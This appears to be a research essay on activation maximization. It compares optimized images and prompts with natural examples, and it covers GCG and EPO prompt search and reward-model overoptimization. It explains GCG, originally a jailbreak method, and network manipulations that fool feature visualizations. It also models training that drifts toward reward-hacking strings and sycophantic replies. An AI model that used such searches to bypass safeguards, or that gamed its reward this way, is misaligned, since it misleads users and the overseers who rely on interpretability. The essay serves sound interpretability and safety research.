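The defence doesn't work against every attack. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained AlexNet to respond strongly to anything close to two chosen photographs. For the units of a whole layer, this changed both the optimized pictures and the photographs that activated them most. Bareeva and colleagues object that the attack does not explicitly preserve the network's internal activations, so it may have changed what the units do, not just how they appear.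 The attack would also be easy to notice, because most units in the layer ended up with the same pictures.

### Different paths to the same output

Few networks have been sabotaged, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They made pictures for ten randomly chosen classes and measured, at each layer, how similar the activations for a picture were to those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the similarities so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

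The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, a picture made for "cat" resembled a photograph of a cat about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane did. The pictures' unfamiliarity to the network doesn't explain the low scores on its own. When the team repeated the measurement with photographs of objects outside the network's training classes, two photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than a picture and a photograph were, except in the last few layers.

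Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one visualization method. Their measure also appears to compare activations position by position. The visualizations repeat a motif across the whole frame, while a photograph usually has one object near the middle, so some of the difference may be due to layout. Even so, the result makes it likely that the output unit reaches its high score partly through intermediate features that photographs of the class rarely activate together. Good accuracy on photographs is not evidence that the network handles such combinations sensibly.

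Görgün and colleagues found a similar mismatch near the end of a network. They mapped the activations in the second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog, and the photographs formed five separate clusters. Pictures from the older Fourier method all landed in one spot, away from every photograph. DeepInversion's pictures landed in the right clusters, although it was hard to see a dog in them. People therefore can't tell from a picture's appearance how similar its activations are to those of real photographs.

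### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

These mismatches would matter less if the location of a function's peak determined its other values. Consider two functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x^{20}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{20}.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both increase from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so they have the same lowest and highest points. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.000001 and $g$ is about 0.999999. Someone who knows only the extreme points can't tell whether the input halfway between them gives nearly the lowest value or nearly the highest.

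Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose somebody knows where a function is lowest and highest, and its values there, and uses some rule to predict the rest. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. No rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every function, there is another function with the same extreme points for which the rule's prediction $\hat f$ is off by at least that much somewhere:

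$$\max_x\, |f'(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}).$$

This remains true if the function is known to be a neural network, or to rise steadily as $f$ and $g$ do.

Knowing a limit on how quickly a function can change helps, but only if the limit is tight. If the slope in the example above could never exceed 1, only the straight line $f(x) = x$ would fit, so the two extreme points would determine the whole function. Once the slope can be twice the average slope between the lowest and highest points, the best guarantee on the error is again half the range.

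Robust training makes a network's scores change more slowly, so the theory suggests that pictures from robust networks should be more reliable. Geirhos and colleagues tried their second manipulation on a robust ResNet-50 and found a smaller gap between the search's activations and those of photographs. Some photographs activated a unit more strongly than its optimized picture did. This supports Grace's side, because the search had less room to find something extreme. But the team could still make a whole layer's pictures nearly identical by letting the extra term affect a few photographs, and accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

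The theorem is about the worst case, and training doesn't select functions for being hard to interpret. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often that happens. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since several functions can share the same top ten photographs and differ on the rest. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much people can learn from either kind of image.

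### Tests with people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activate part of Inception-V1. In some trials these images were optimized with the method of Olah's group, and in others they were photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates the same part. Ten people took part in one experiment and 23 in another.

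In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more, which requires knowing what in the photograph causes the activation. The team recruited 323 people online, and its two lead researchers also did the task.

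| Task | With optimized pictures | With photographs | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (10 people) | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| The same task (23 people) | 72% | 91% | – |
| The same task, with a single example image (23 people) | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Optimized pictures do contain some information about ordinary behaviour, since people who saw them did better than chance and better than people who were shown none. In the task with two photographs, real examples were clearly more useful, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than other people. Choosing units that Olah's group had singled out as easy to interpret made no significant difference.

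This comparison arguably favours photographs, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mostly meant to help us understand how networks handle natural inputs. That is a good answer if the question is whether a concept is right on ordinary cases. But they drew their test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range, so the results may overstate how well people can predict more typical responses.

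The task with covered copies should have suited optimized pictures better, but there they did about as well as photographs, and neither helped much. Without any examples, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time. The task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small advantage. The squares were all the same size and often covered more or less than the important part, and the lead researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants.

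Both experiments used a single network and a visualization method from 2017. MACO's pictures later helped people with a similar task when the older method's did not, so better constraints can make a difference. Better networks apparently do not help, since *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that, across many image models, neither larger models nor larger training sets made single units easier for people to interpret.

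### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* defends optimization on the ground that, unlike photographs, it separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. This is true of the optimized picture itself. An unconstrained search changes each pixel only to raise the activation, so the patterns it produces cause the high score. But these patterns need not be what makes the unit respond to photographs, as the doughnut example shows. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the claim about photographs and found no evidence that optimized pictures help people understand the causes better, though the pictures may contain causal information that people can't extract.

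Photographs can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, whereas a search usually returns one extreme case. Olah and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of evidence work well together. The optimized picture for one unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then ran several searches at once with a penalty for similar results, and some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

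Optimization can also reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing. When Görgün and colleagues visualized the units that contribute most to the class "pineapple", some pictures showed assorted fruit. Many training photographs for that class also show assorted fruit, and the network had apparently learned to use it as a clue.

Strong constraints weaken the argument from causes, because they can put the correlates back into the image. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualization method with a strong prior might produce a realistic cow in a field. People would recognize it, and the network would process it much as it processes photographs, so it would also pass the team's comparison of activations. Only a test that separates cows from grass, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach or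 of an empty meadow, would show that the unit does not respond to cows.

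## Prompts optimized to maximize a feature in a language model

The searches described so far looked for images, but an AI that plans in words would search over text. Text can't be changed invisibly, but nearly every possible input is gibberish. To find out whether text behaves like images, researchers have searched for the text that most activates a chosen part of a language model, and their results conflict.

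### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and computes everything else from those embeddings. Gradient ascent works on images because it can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Gradient ascent can adjust an embedding to raise an activation, but the adjusted embedding usually belongs to no token and so corresponds to no text. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) mentions an earlier attempt of this kind on BERT, an early Google language model. Replacing each optimized embedding with that of the nearest token could leave the activation low.

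One way around the problem is to let each position hold a mixture of tokens and push the mixture toward a single token during the search. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* uses this method to label a feature with one token, and it found sensible labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers. But most researchers who want a whole prompt keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to shortlist replacements.

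Suppose position $p$ in a text $t$ holds token $j$, whose embedding is $E_j$. If token $k$ replaces it, giving the text $t'$, the activation $f$ changes by about

$$f(t') - f(t) \approx (E_k - E_j)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_p},$$

where $e_p$ is the embedding at that position. One calculation of the gradient gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Applied to a feature, it works like this:

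1. Start with a prompt of random tokens.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position, for example the top 512.
3. Make a few dozen new prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all of them, keep the one with the highest activation, and return to step 2.

The last step is necessary because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one.

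### Trading activation for fluency

Nothing in GCG favours readable text, so it usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\log p(t_i \,|\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $H_i$ is the *cross-entropy* of token $i$, which is large when a language model would not have predicted that token from the ones before it. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so the objective is the same as

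$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\log p(t).$$

This is the compromise between score and prior that Zhou's group derived for images, with $\beta = n/\lambda$ and a language model in place of the model of photographs.

Thompson and colleagues knew no reliable way to choose $\lambda$ in advance, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once and keeps the best prompt found for each. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt and picks the best of all 256 for each value. Every 30 steps it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape dead ends. A run therefore yields prompts ranging from fluent ones with modest activations to unreadable ones with high activations.

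The team tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, using 12-token prompts. In one test, they searched for prompts that would make the model predict a chosen next word, such as "dog". They maximized the difference between the logit for "dog" and the highest logit of any other token. They banned prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise often just repeated the word.

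Fluency is measured here by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A perplexity of 72 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 72 equally likely tokens. A typical 12-token excerpt from the model's training text has a perplexity of about 40. The table shows some prompts from two runs.

| Margin for "dog" | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
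| −1.58 | 72 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` |
| 0.97 | 91 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` |
| 3.24 | 208 | `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` |

Early in the search, changing "a" to "your" makes "dog" the most likely next word and leaves the prompt almost as fluent. The last step in the table makes "dog" about four times as likely relative to its closest alternative, but makes the prompt more than $10^{20}$ times less probable. This looks like the trade-off that Fel's group measured between an image's logit and its plausibility. Even the least readable prompt is still related to dogs, since it contains "canine".

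Thompson and colleagues also ran the search 60 times on a single unit in the tenth layer that responds to phrases introducing an example. Ordinary phrases such as "so for example" activated it strongly, as did the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Some of the odder prompts ended in "example f.ie." or "for EX'd example". The team thinks the unit responds to several phrases, so a prompt can raise the activation by including more than one. Early image searches similarly produced pictures covered with copies of one motif.

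The two strongest prompts reached an activation of about 10.2. One was mostly junk, with fragments such as "Thedate*KKril%)", but ended in the word "example", and the other ended in "so for example". All kinds of text produced activations below about 5, but nearly all the text above 5 contained a phrase about examples. In this case the unit tracked its apparent concept *better* at high activations, the reverse of extremal Goodhart. By contrast, a unit in the third layer responded to list numbers such as "1:", to words like "modules" and to "depending", and even its strongest prompts were a jumble of these.

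A further test compared EPO with scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text. For each of 50 random directions in each of seven layers, both methods looked for prompts whose activations pointed that way. EPO did much better when it could use any prompt, but almost all of the extra activation came from prompts that nobody would write. When EPO was limited to prompts about as fluent as normal text, scanning did slightly better.

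### Fluent text with the wrong meaning

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for search methods meant to produce readable text. One of its tasks is to activate 205 sparse autoencoder latents from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark includes latents that vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage.

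A prompt counts as fluent if its average cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes very predictable text, which often just repeats a word. To check the measure, five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences, and their average ratings ranked them in nearly the same order as cross-entropy did (a rank correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence that cross-entropy can rank sentences by fluency, but it doesn't justify the upper limit, which is loose. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. The prompt ending in "example f.ie.", which Thompson's team measured at 8.0, would pass as fluent if measurements from different models are comparable.

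Within these limits, EPO's prompts activated about 95% of the latents more strongly than the best examples from a large body of ordinary text did. They also beat GPT-4o on about 97%, even though GPT-4o had a description of each latent and its top examples. On Gemma's latents, EPO's prompts averaged about 3.1 times the highest activation in ordinary text. That average is uncertain because some of the reference values must be too low. By the same measure, one ordinary example reached 35 times the supposed maximum for ordinary text.

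Optimized prompts sometimes went beyond ordinary text but stayed within the concept. The top examples for one latent suggested that it responds to current celebrities, but the search got higher activations with prompts that named famous people from the past. The latent's concept was evidently broader than its top examples implied.

Graham and colleagues also improved the search with other language models. In one version, GPT-4o rewrites the candidate prompts every 50 steps. In another, a model that can fill gaps in a text keeps the tokens with the highest activations and rewrites most of the others. Both versions reached higher activations than plain EPO on most latents. The more natural suggestions helped, probably because the search could change several tokens at once and escape prompts that no single replacement could improve.

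The benchmark's other main task is to edit one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later. In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it either "sound" or "rash". In the original version of the editable sentence, he had consulted researchers and studied other countries' systems. A person asked to make "rash" more likely would probably write that he had rushed the plan. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes the word "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition.

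The score was the logit of the token "rash", which can mean hasty or a skin condition, so it didn't measure whether the experts thought the plan was hasty. The sentence is also close to nonsense, but that is a lesser problem, because a fluent sentence about a politician with shingles would have exploited the same ambiguity. A prior can make such an answer read better without making it more relevant, just as a prior over photographs made a face detector's odder images look more natural.

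Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO had inserted the target word in eight, used a double meaning in one, and used a conjunction to reverse a sentence's meaning in another. The version of EPO assisted by GPT-4o inserted the word in only two and used neither of the other tricks. GPT-4o alone, when told the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories. In this task, writing a natural sentence with the goal in mind worked better than optimizing the text for the score, which gives some support to the view that an AI should plan by sampling.

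### When the strange prompts score too low

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *ADAPT*, testing four search methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They suspected that existing methods often failed to find what a latent responds to. If a latent is active for only one word in a huge vocabulary, the search has little to guide it until it happens to try that word.

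Their experiments support this suspicion. On a sample of 50 latents, a replacement's position on GCG's shortlist was a poor predictor of whether it would raise the activation, although the top positions accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The results also depended on chance. When the team repeated the search from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in ordinary text. Starting from text the model had generated gave better results than starting from random tokens 62% of the time.

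Their own method, ADAPT, first builds prompts token by token from the model's next-token predictions. It then replaces tokens, using the gradient to choose about half of the replacements and drawing the rest from the model's predictions. It keeps the prompts in three groups that don't compete with one another, so that an early success in one group can't displace a prompt in another that might end up better. It penalizes improbable text mostly toward the end. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6%.

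In this comparison, GCG also beat EPO on 63% of latents, whereas EPO easily won in ContextBench. The two teams set up GCG differently. Cardoso's team ran six GCG searches for each latent and counted only the best result, while Graham's team ran GCG on one prompt at a time and compared only results within the fluency limits. Neither ranking shows that a fluency penalty is good or bad in itself.

Three people, one of them a member of the team, rated how much sense the prompts made for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation and the examples from ordinary text that activated it most strongly, then three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty, and one from ADAPT. A rating of 1 meant they could see no pattern, and 5 meant the pattern was obvious and matched the examples.

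For GCG's prompts, activations and ratings had a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that beat the ordinary examples were easy to interpret, even though GCG does nothing to make text readable. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, and larger penalties lowered the activations. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than those from the other two methods. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximizing the activation recovers the pattern behind a latent instead of exploiting artifacts.

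This is the strongest evidence from language models for Grace's side. In the image searches, the strange results scored highest, and constraints had to keep the search away from them. If Cardoso and colleagues are right, the strange prompts are mostly failed searches, and a better search would produce something more recognizable. An unreadable prompt can also contain the right idea. When the team maximized a latent for Marvel films together with one for magnets, the resulting prompt included the words "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, the hero of the Iron Man films, which combine the two concepts much as the songbird with a gazelle's horns did.

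But the correlation compares different latents. Suppose ordinary text activates each of two latents up to 10. If the search reaches only 4 on the first, it has probably missed the pattern that latent responds to, and if it reaches 11 on the second, it has probably found that latent's pattern. Cases like these give a strong correlation between activation and interpretability, but they don't show what would happen if a search pushed the second latent to 30, the situation Soares was asking about.

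The ratings may also be too high, because the raters knew what each latent was supposed to detect, and a prompt could get a 3 even if its pattern was understandable only with that knowledge. Similarly, some of the fooling images of 2014 resembled their classes once a person knew the label. ADAPT's success doesn't show that priors are useless, because its prompts come largely from the model's predictions. Ordinary language therefore influences the path of the search even when the penalty is small, much as natural coordinates did in the image searches.

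### Why text might differ from images

The difference in targets may explain much of the contrast. A class logit such as "starfish" depends on many features, and a search can raise it by combining them in ways that no photograph does. Many latents respond mainly to one word and its variants. The easiest way to activate a latent for "little" is to write "little", and stranger text may not work any better. ContextBench gives this explanation some support. Its searches that used help from other models exceeded ordinary text by the widest margins on latents that respond to many different words, so broad concepts seem to give a search more room to exceed ordinary text.

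Prompt length probably matters too. Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial images depends on adding up tiny effects across more than 100,000 input values. A 10-token prompt has only ten places to change, and one of them usually has to hold the word that the latent responds to. The searches in ContextBench used prompts of up to 36 tokens and reached activations well above those of ordinary text, which fits this explanation. But the measurements also differed, since Cardoso and colleagues took the activation at the last token, while Graham and colleagues took the highest value anywhere in the prompt.

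Short texts are vulnerable to adversarial changes, however. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that replacing or adding a single token could switch more than 60% of the latents they selected on or off. Simple detectors for the text's overall topic were trained on the same model's activations, and their outputs barely changed. Replacing a word with a synonym switched none of the latents. Some of the changes may have been legitimate, since a new word can add a new idea, but deliberate search found weaknesses that ordinary rewording did not.

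Finally, the searches may be too weak to reach the bad maxima. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens, and a run of EPO tests fewer than 80,000 of them. In the 60 runs on the "example" unit, the highest activation found varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting point. An image search, by contrast, can take thousands of steps along a gradient that reliably increases the activation. Nobody can tell from the present results whether a much stronger text search would keep finding recognizable prompts, as Cardoso and colleagues expect, or would eventually find meaningless strings that produce higher activations.

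### How models process unreadable prompts

A prompt that looks like gibberish to a person may be simpler than it seems. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for 10-token prompts that make a model continue with a given sentence, then analyzed the prompts they found. They studied six models with up to 12 billion parameters, mainly a version of Pythia about half that size.

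In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation at all. The search always fills ten token positions, so some of the nonsense is padding. Other tokens were necessary, but many unrelated tokens would have worked equally well in their place. The rest were keywords with at least a loose connection to the continuation. For example, a prompt that made the model write that something would "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they".

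The last token in these prompts mattered most. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in the model's training text, but the last token and the first word of the continuation were about as likely to occur together as words in normal writing. The tokens that the four researchers marked as important were also harder to replace. Shortening and altering ordinary prompts had some of the same effects, so they think the optimized prompts exploit the way language models normally process text.

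In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined the activations that optimized prompts produce. They started with ordinary prompts and used GCG to find unreadable ones that had nearly the same effect on what the model would write next, measured by KL divergence. They did this with 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, and with a small model that they had trained on children's stories, using whole words as tokens. In the small model, the unreadable counterpart of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles".

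The optimized prompts used words that are rare in the training text. Their most influential tokens were mainly nouns and punctuation marks, but ordinary prompts also depend heavily on these. A simple classifier using a small number of the models' activations could distinguish optimized prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, while a similar classifier did little better than chance at separating two sets of ordinary prompts.

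The team also converted each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for an ordinary prompt and its unreadable counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In the other models, the predictions tended to differ from the start but also converged in the last few layers.

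Geirhos's group found something similar in an image classifier, where the activations for optimized images resembled those for photographs of the same class only in the last third of the layers. In both kinds of network, an unnatural input can produce an ordinary-looking output through unusual internal processing. This is a problem for testing a concept by its output alone. It may also be useful, since Melamed and colleagues suggest that a simple detector could flag an optimized prompt before the model has finished processing it.

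Optimized prompts don't seem to work through a separate mechanism from ordinary prompts. Setting to zero the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt changed the models' predictions, but in most layers by about the same amount for both kinds. If the optimized prompts had depended on activations that ordinary prompts don't use, the predictions for them should have changed more.

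These two teams searched for prompts that affect the model's output in a particular way. If a search instead targets a latent in a middle layer, the model has fewer layers in which to process the prompt in an unusual way. This could be another reason why Cardoso and colleagues got recognizable prompts.

### Evidence from larger models

All the feature searches above used models with 12 billion adjustable numbers or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models don't simply ignore gibberish. Using two models with 7 billion adjustable numbers, the team searched for unreadable versions of short texts that the models could translate back into the originals. They then gave the unreadable versions to other models and asked questions about them in plain English.

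The first set of texts described things that don't exist, so no model could answer from memory. The second set was simple arithmetic problems. For comparison, the team shuffled the words of each text and inserted random symbols. The table shows the share of questions that three of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Texts | Original | Optimized gibberish | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
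| Llama-3-8B | Invented facts | 99% | 63% | 29% |
| Llama-3-70B | Invented facts | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | Invented facts | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | Arithmetic | 58% | 50% | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B | Arithmetic | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 95% | 53% | 25% |

The larger Llama model answered more questions about the gibberish than the smaller one, and the strings also worked on models not used in the search. Duan and colleagues compare this with the work of Ilyas's group on images, and argue that unreadable strings contain information that models can use.

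The comparison is only partly fair, because the patterns that Ilyas's group studied were nearly invisible, whereas these strings contain many of the original words. The search started from a shuffled copy of the text, so the unreadable version of a problem about starfish still includes "starfish", "seastar", "collected" and "arms". A patient person could probably work out some of it. A model's ability to interpret such a string is a useful skill as well as a possible weakness.

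Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, paired with normal answers. These models did about as well as models trained on readable instructions, winning between 47% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can learn a lot from the answers alone. On one common-sense test, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training on the unreadable instructions and 60.4% after training with no instructions.

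*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) applies fluent search to broad traits. It looks for readable prompts that steer a model as far as possible from a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The prompts significantly reduced sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, and did much better than handwritten ones. Such traits are much broader targets than a latent for one word, so they are a better place to look for the failures Soares expects. But a prompt that makes a model less sycophantic is useful even if it is far from the maximum, and requiring prompts to be readable keeps the search close to ordinary language.

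## What the vision results predict for maximizing a value feature

Most of the features that researchers have maximized in language models respond to something narrow, such as the word "little" or Marvel films. A value feature, which responds to something like honesty or kindness, is a much broader target. People might also want to act on the results, since an AI that could find the kindest reply or the most beneficial plan would be far more useful than one that could find the most starfish-like picture.

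### Prompts, responses and plans

The closest equivalent of an image is a prompt, which is only an input to the model. The search swaps tokens to raise the activation of a feature, such as one for kindness. If that feature behaves like an image classifier's class scores, a search that ignores fluency should far exceed the highest activation that ordinary text produces. Its best prompts should be jumbles of words associated with kindness and fragments that mean nothing to people. A fluency penalty should make the prompts readable but lower the activation somewhat. The results on narrow latents suggest that the prompts might be more recognizable than this. But the ContextBench results suggest that a search could exceed ordinary text by more on a feature as broad as kindness.

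Maximizing a value feature usually means changing the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The same weights have to serve every user, so an unconstrained search should favour whatever raises the score regardless of the question. The model would probably answer everything with stock phrases and bursts of warmth, much as the generator search of 2016 kept drawing the same cardoon. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour should restore variety and relevance, but its responses would then rarely be kinder than the kindest ones it occasionally gave before.

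If the AI scores plans, it first predicts each plan's outcome, and the feature responds to that prediction. A plan can therefore score highly because the prediction is wrong, or because the predicted outcome activates the feature without being good. An unconstrained search should find plans of both kinds. It might, for instance, choose a plan that would have people spend their days reciting compliments to each other. Limiting the search to familiar kinds of plan should produce outcomes that make sense, but would exclude most solutions that nobody has tried.

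Go offers some evidence that capable planners have such gaps. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chooses its moves by searching ahead with a learned evaluation of positions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a rival program that beat KataGo in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The rival was trained to find KataGo's mistakes, so the result shows that they exist but not that KataGo's own search would run into them. The essay rates the risk that a system will exploit its grader as high if the system trains on a learned reward, and as low to medium if it imitates examples. It adds that imitation only reaches roughly human performance.

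Testing any of these predictions requires measuring the feature's activation and collecting ratings from people who don't know what the search was for. If the vision results carry over, both should rise at first, and then the ratings should fall while the activation keeps rising. Ratings that kept rising however long an unconstrained search ran would be strong evidence for Grace's side.

### Training with a KL penalty

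AI developers already train language models to raise a learned score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from its original behaviour.

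Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives to response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $r(y)$ the score. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exponential form that Zhou's group derived for images, with the original language model in place of the model of photographs. It is the best result for the same reason as before, since one can rewrite the objective as

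$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The only change is that $\beta$ now multiplies the penalty instead of the score, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their dog has died, and the chatbot has only three possible responses. The original model gives a polite reply 90% of the time, a thoughtful one nearly 10% of the time, and a meaningless string of affectionate words one time in a billion. A kindness feature scores these responses 1, 3 and 8. Their real kindness is 1, 3 and 0, so the feature's score is wrong only for the string.

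| $\beta$ | Polite | Thoughtful | String | Average score | Average real kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 10% | 0.0000001% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | under 0.001% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 0.02% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 84% | 15% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.05% | 17% | 83% | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 8.0 | 0.0 |

With a moderate penalty, training works as intended. The thoughtful reply becomes the usual one, and the string remains very rare. But the string abruptly overtakes the thoughtful reply when $\beta$ falls to about 0.27. The average score rises all the way down the table, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

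Real training might never reach the last rows, because it learns from responses that the model produces, and a response with a probability of one in a billion would almost never come up. Training could still get there in small steps if each extra affectionate word raised the score a little.

The penalty gives much less protection against errors that look ordinary. At $\beta = 0.5$, a fourth reply that flatters the user, with an original probability of 1% and an undeserved score of 5, would be more than five times as likely as the thoughtful reply. Always giving the flattering reply has a KL divergence of only 4.6, compared with 20.7 for always giving the string. The worst errors in the image experiments were mostly static, which a prior easily rejects, but a value feature's worst errors may include things people say every day.

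### How a value differs from a class

A class logit measures how strongly the evidence favours a class, whereas people want a value in greater degree. Features of both sorts often come from the same kind of training. Many researchers find a feature by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on examples labelled "kind" or "unkind". If a text contains several independent signs $s_i$ of kindness, an ideal classifier's score is

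$$\log\frac{p(\text{kind}\,|\,x)}{p(\text{unkind}\,|\,x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{kind})}{p(\text{unkind})} + \sum_i \log\frac{p(s_i\,|\,\text{kind})}{p(s_i\,|\,\text{unkind})}.$$

Suppose a thank-you is twice as common in kind messages as in unkind ones, and an offer to donate a kidney is a hundred times as common. If each thank-you were independent evidence, ten of them would multiply the odds that a message is kind by 1,024, while the offer would multiply them by 100. A classifier would then be right to be more certain that the message with ten thank-yous is kind, even though the offer is much kinder. Real thank-yous aren't independent, and a good classifier would discount the repeats, but a search for the highest score can still raise the score by piling up small signs, as the early image searches did with dog faces.

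Training on comparisons only partly solves this. The standard formula for reward models gives the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 99% of people prefer $A$, the scores differ by about 4.6, whether $A$ is slightly better written or would save someone's life. The difference measures how reliably people choose $A$, not how much better $A$ is.

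*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem. A language model learned to write training tasks for other models, with a probe's estimate of each task's usefulness as the reward. A probe that can separate good examples from bad ones may not be able to rank the good ones, so a probe could be accurate on new examples and still give nearly the same reward to every task the generator wrote. This left the generator with almost nothing to learn from.

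Someone who wants a picture of a face can also stop the search once the score matches that of an ordinary portrait, but there is no comparable score at which to stop when the goal is to make the world better.

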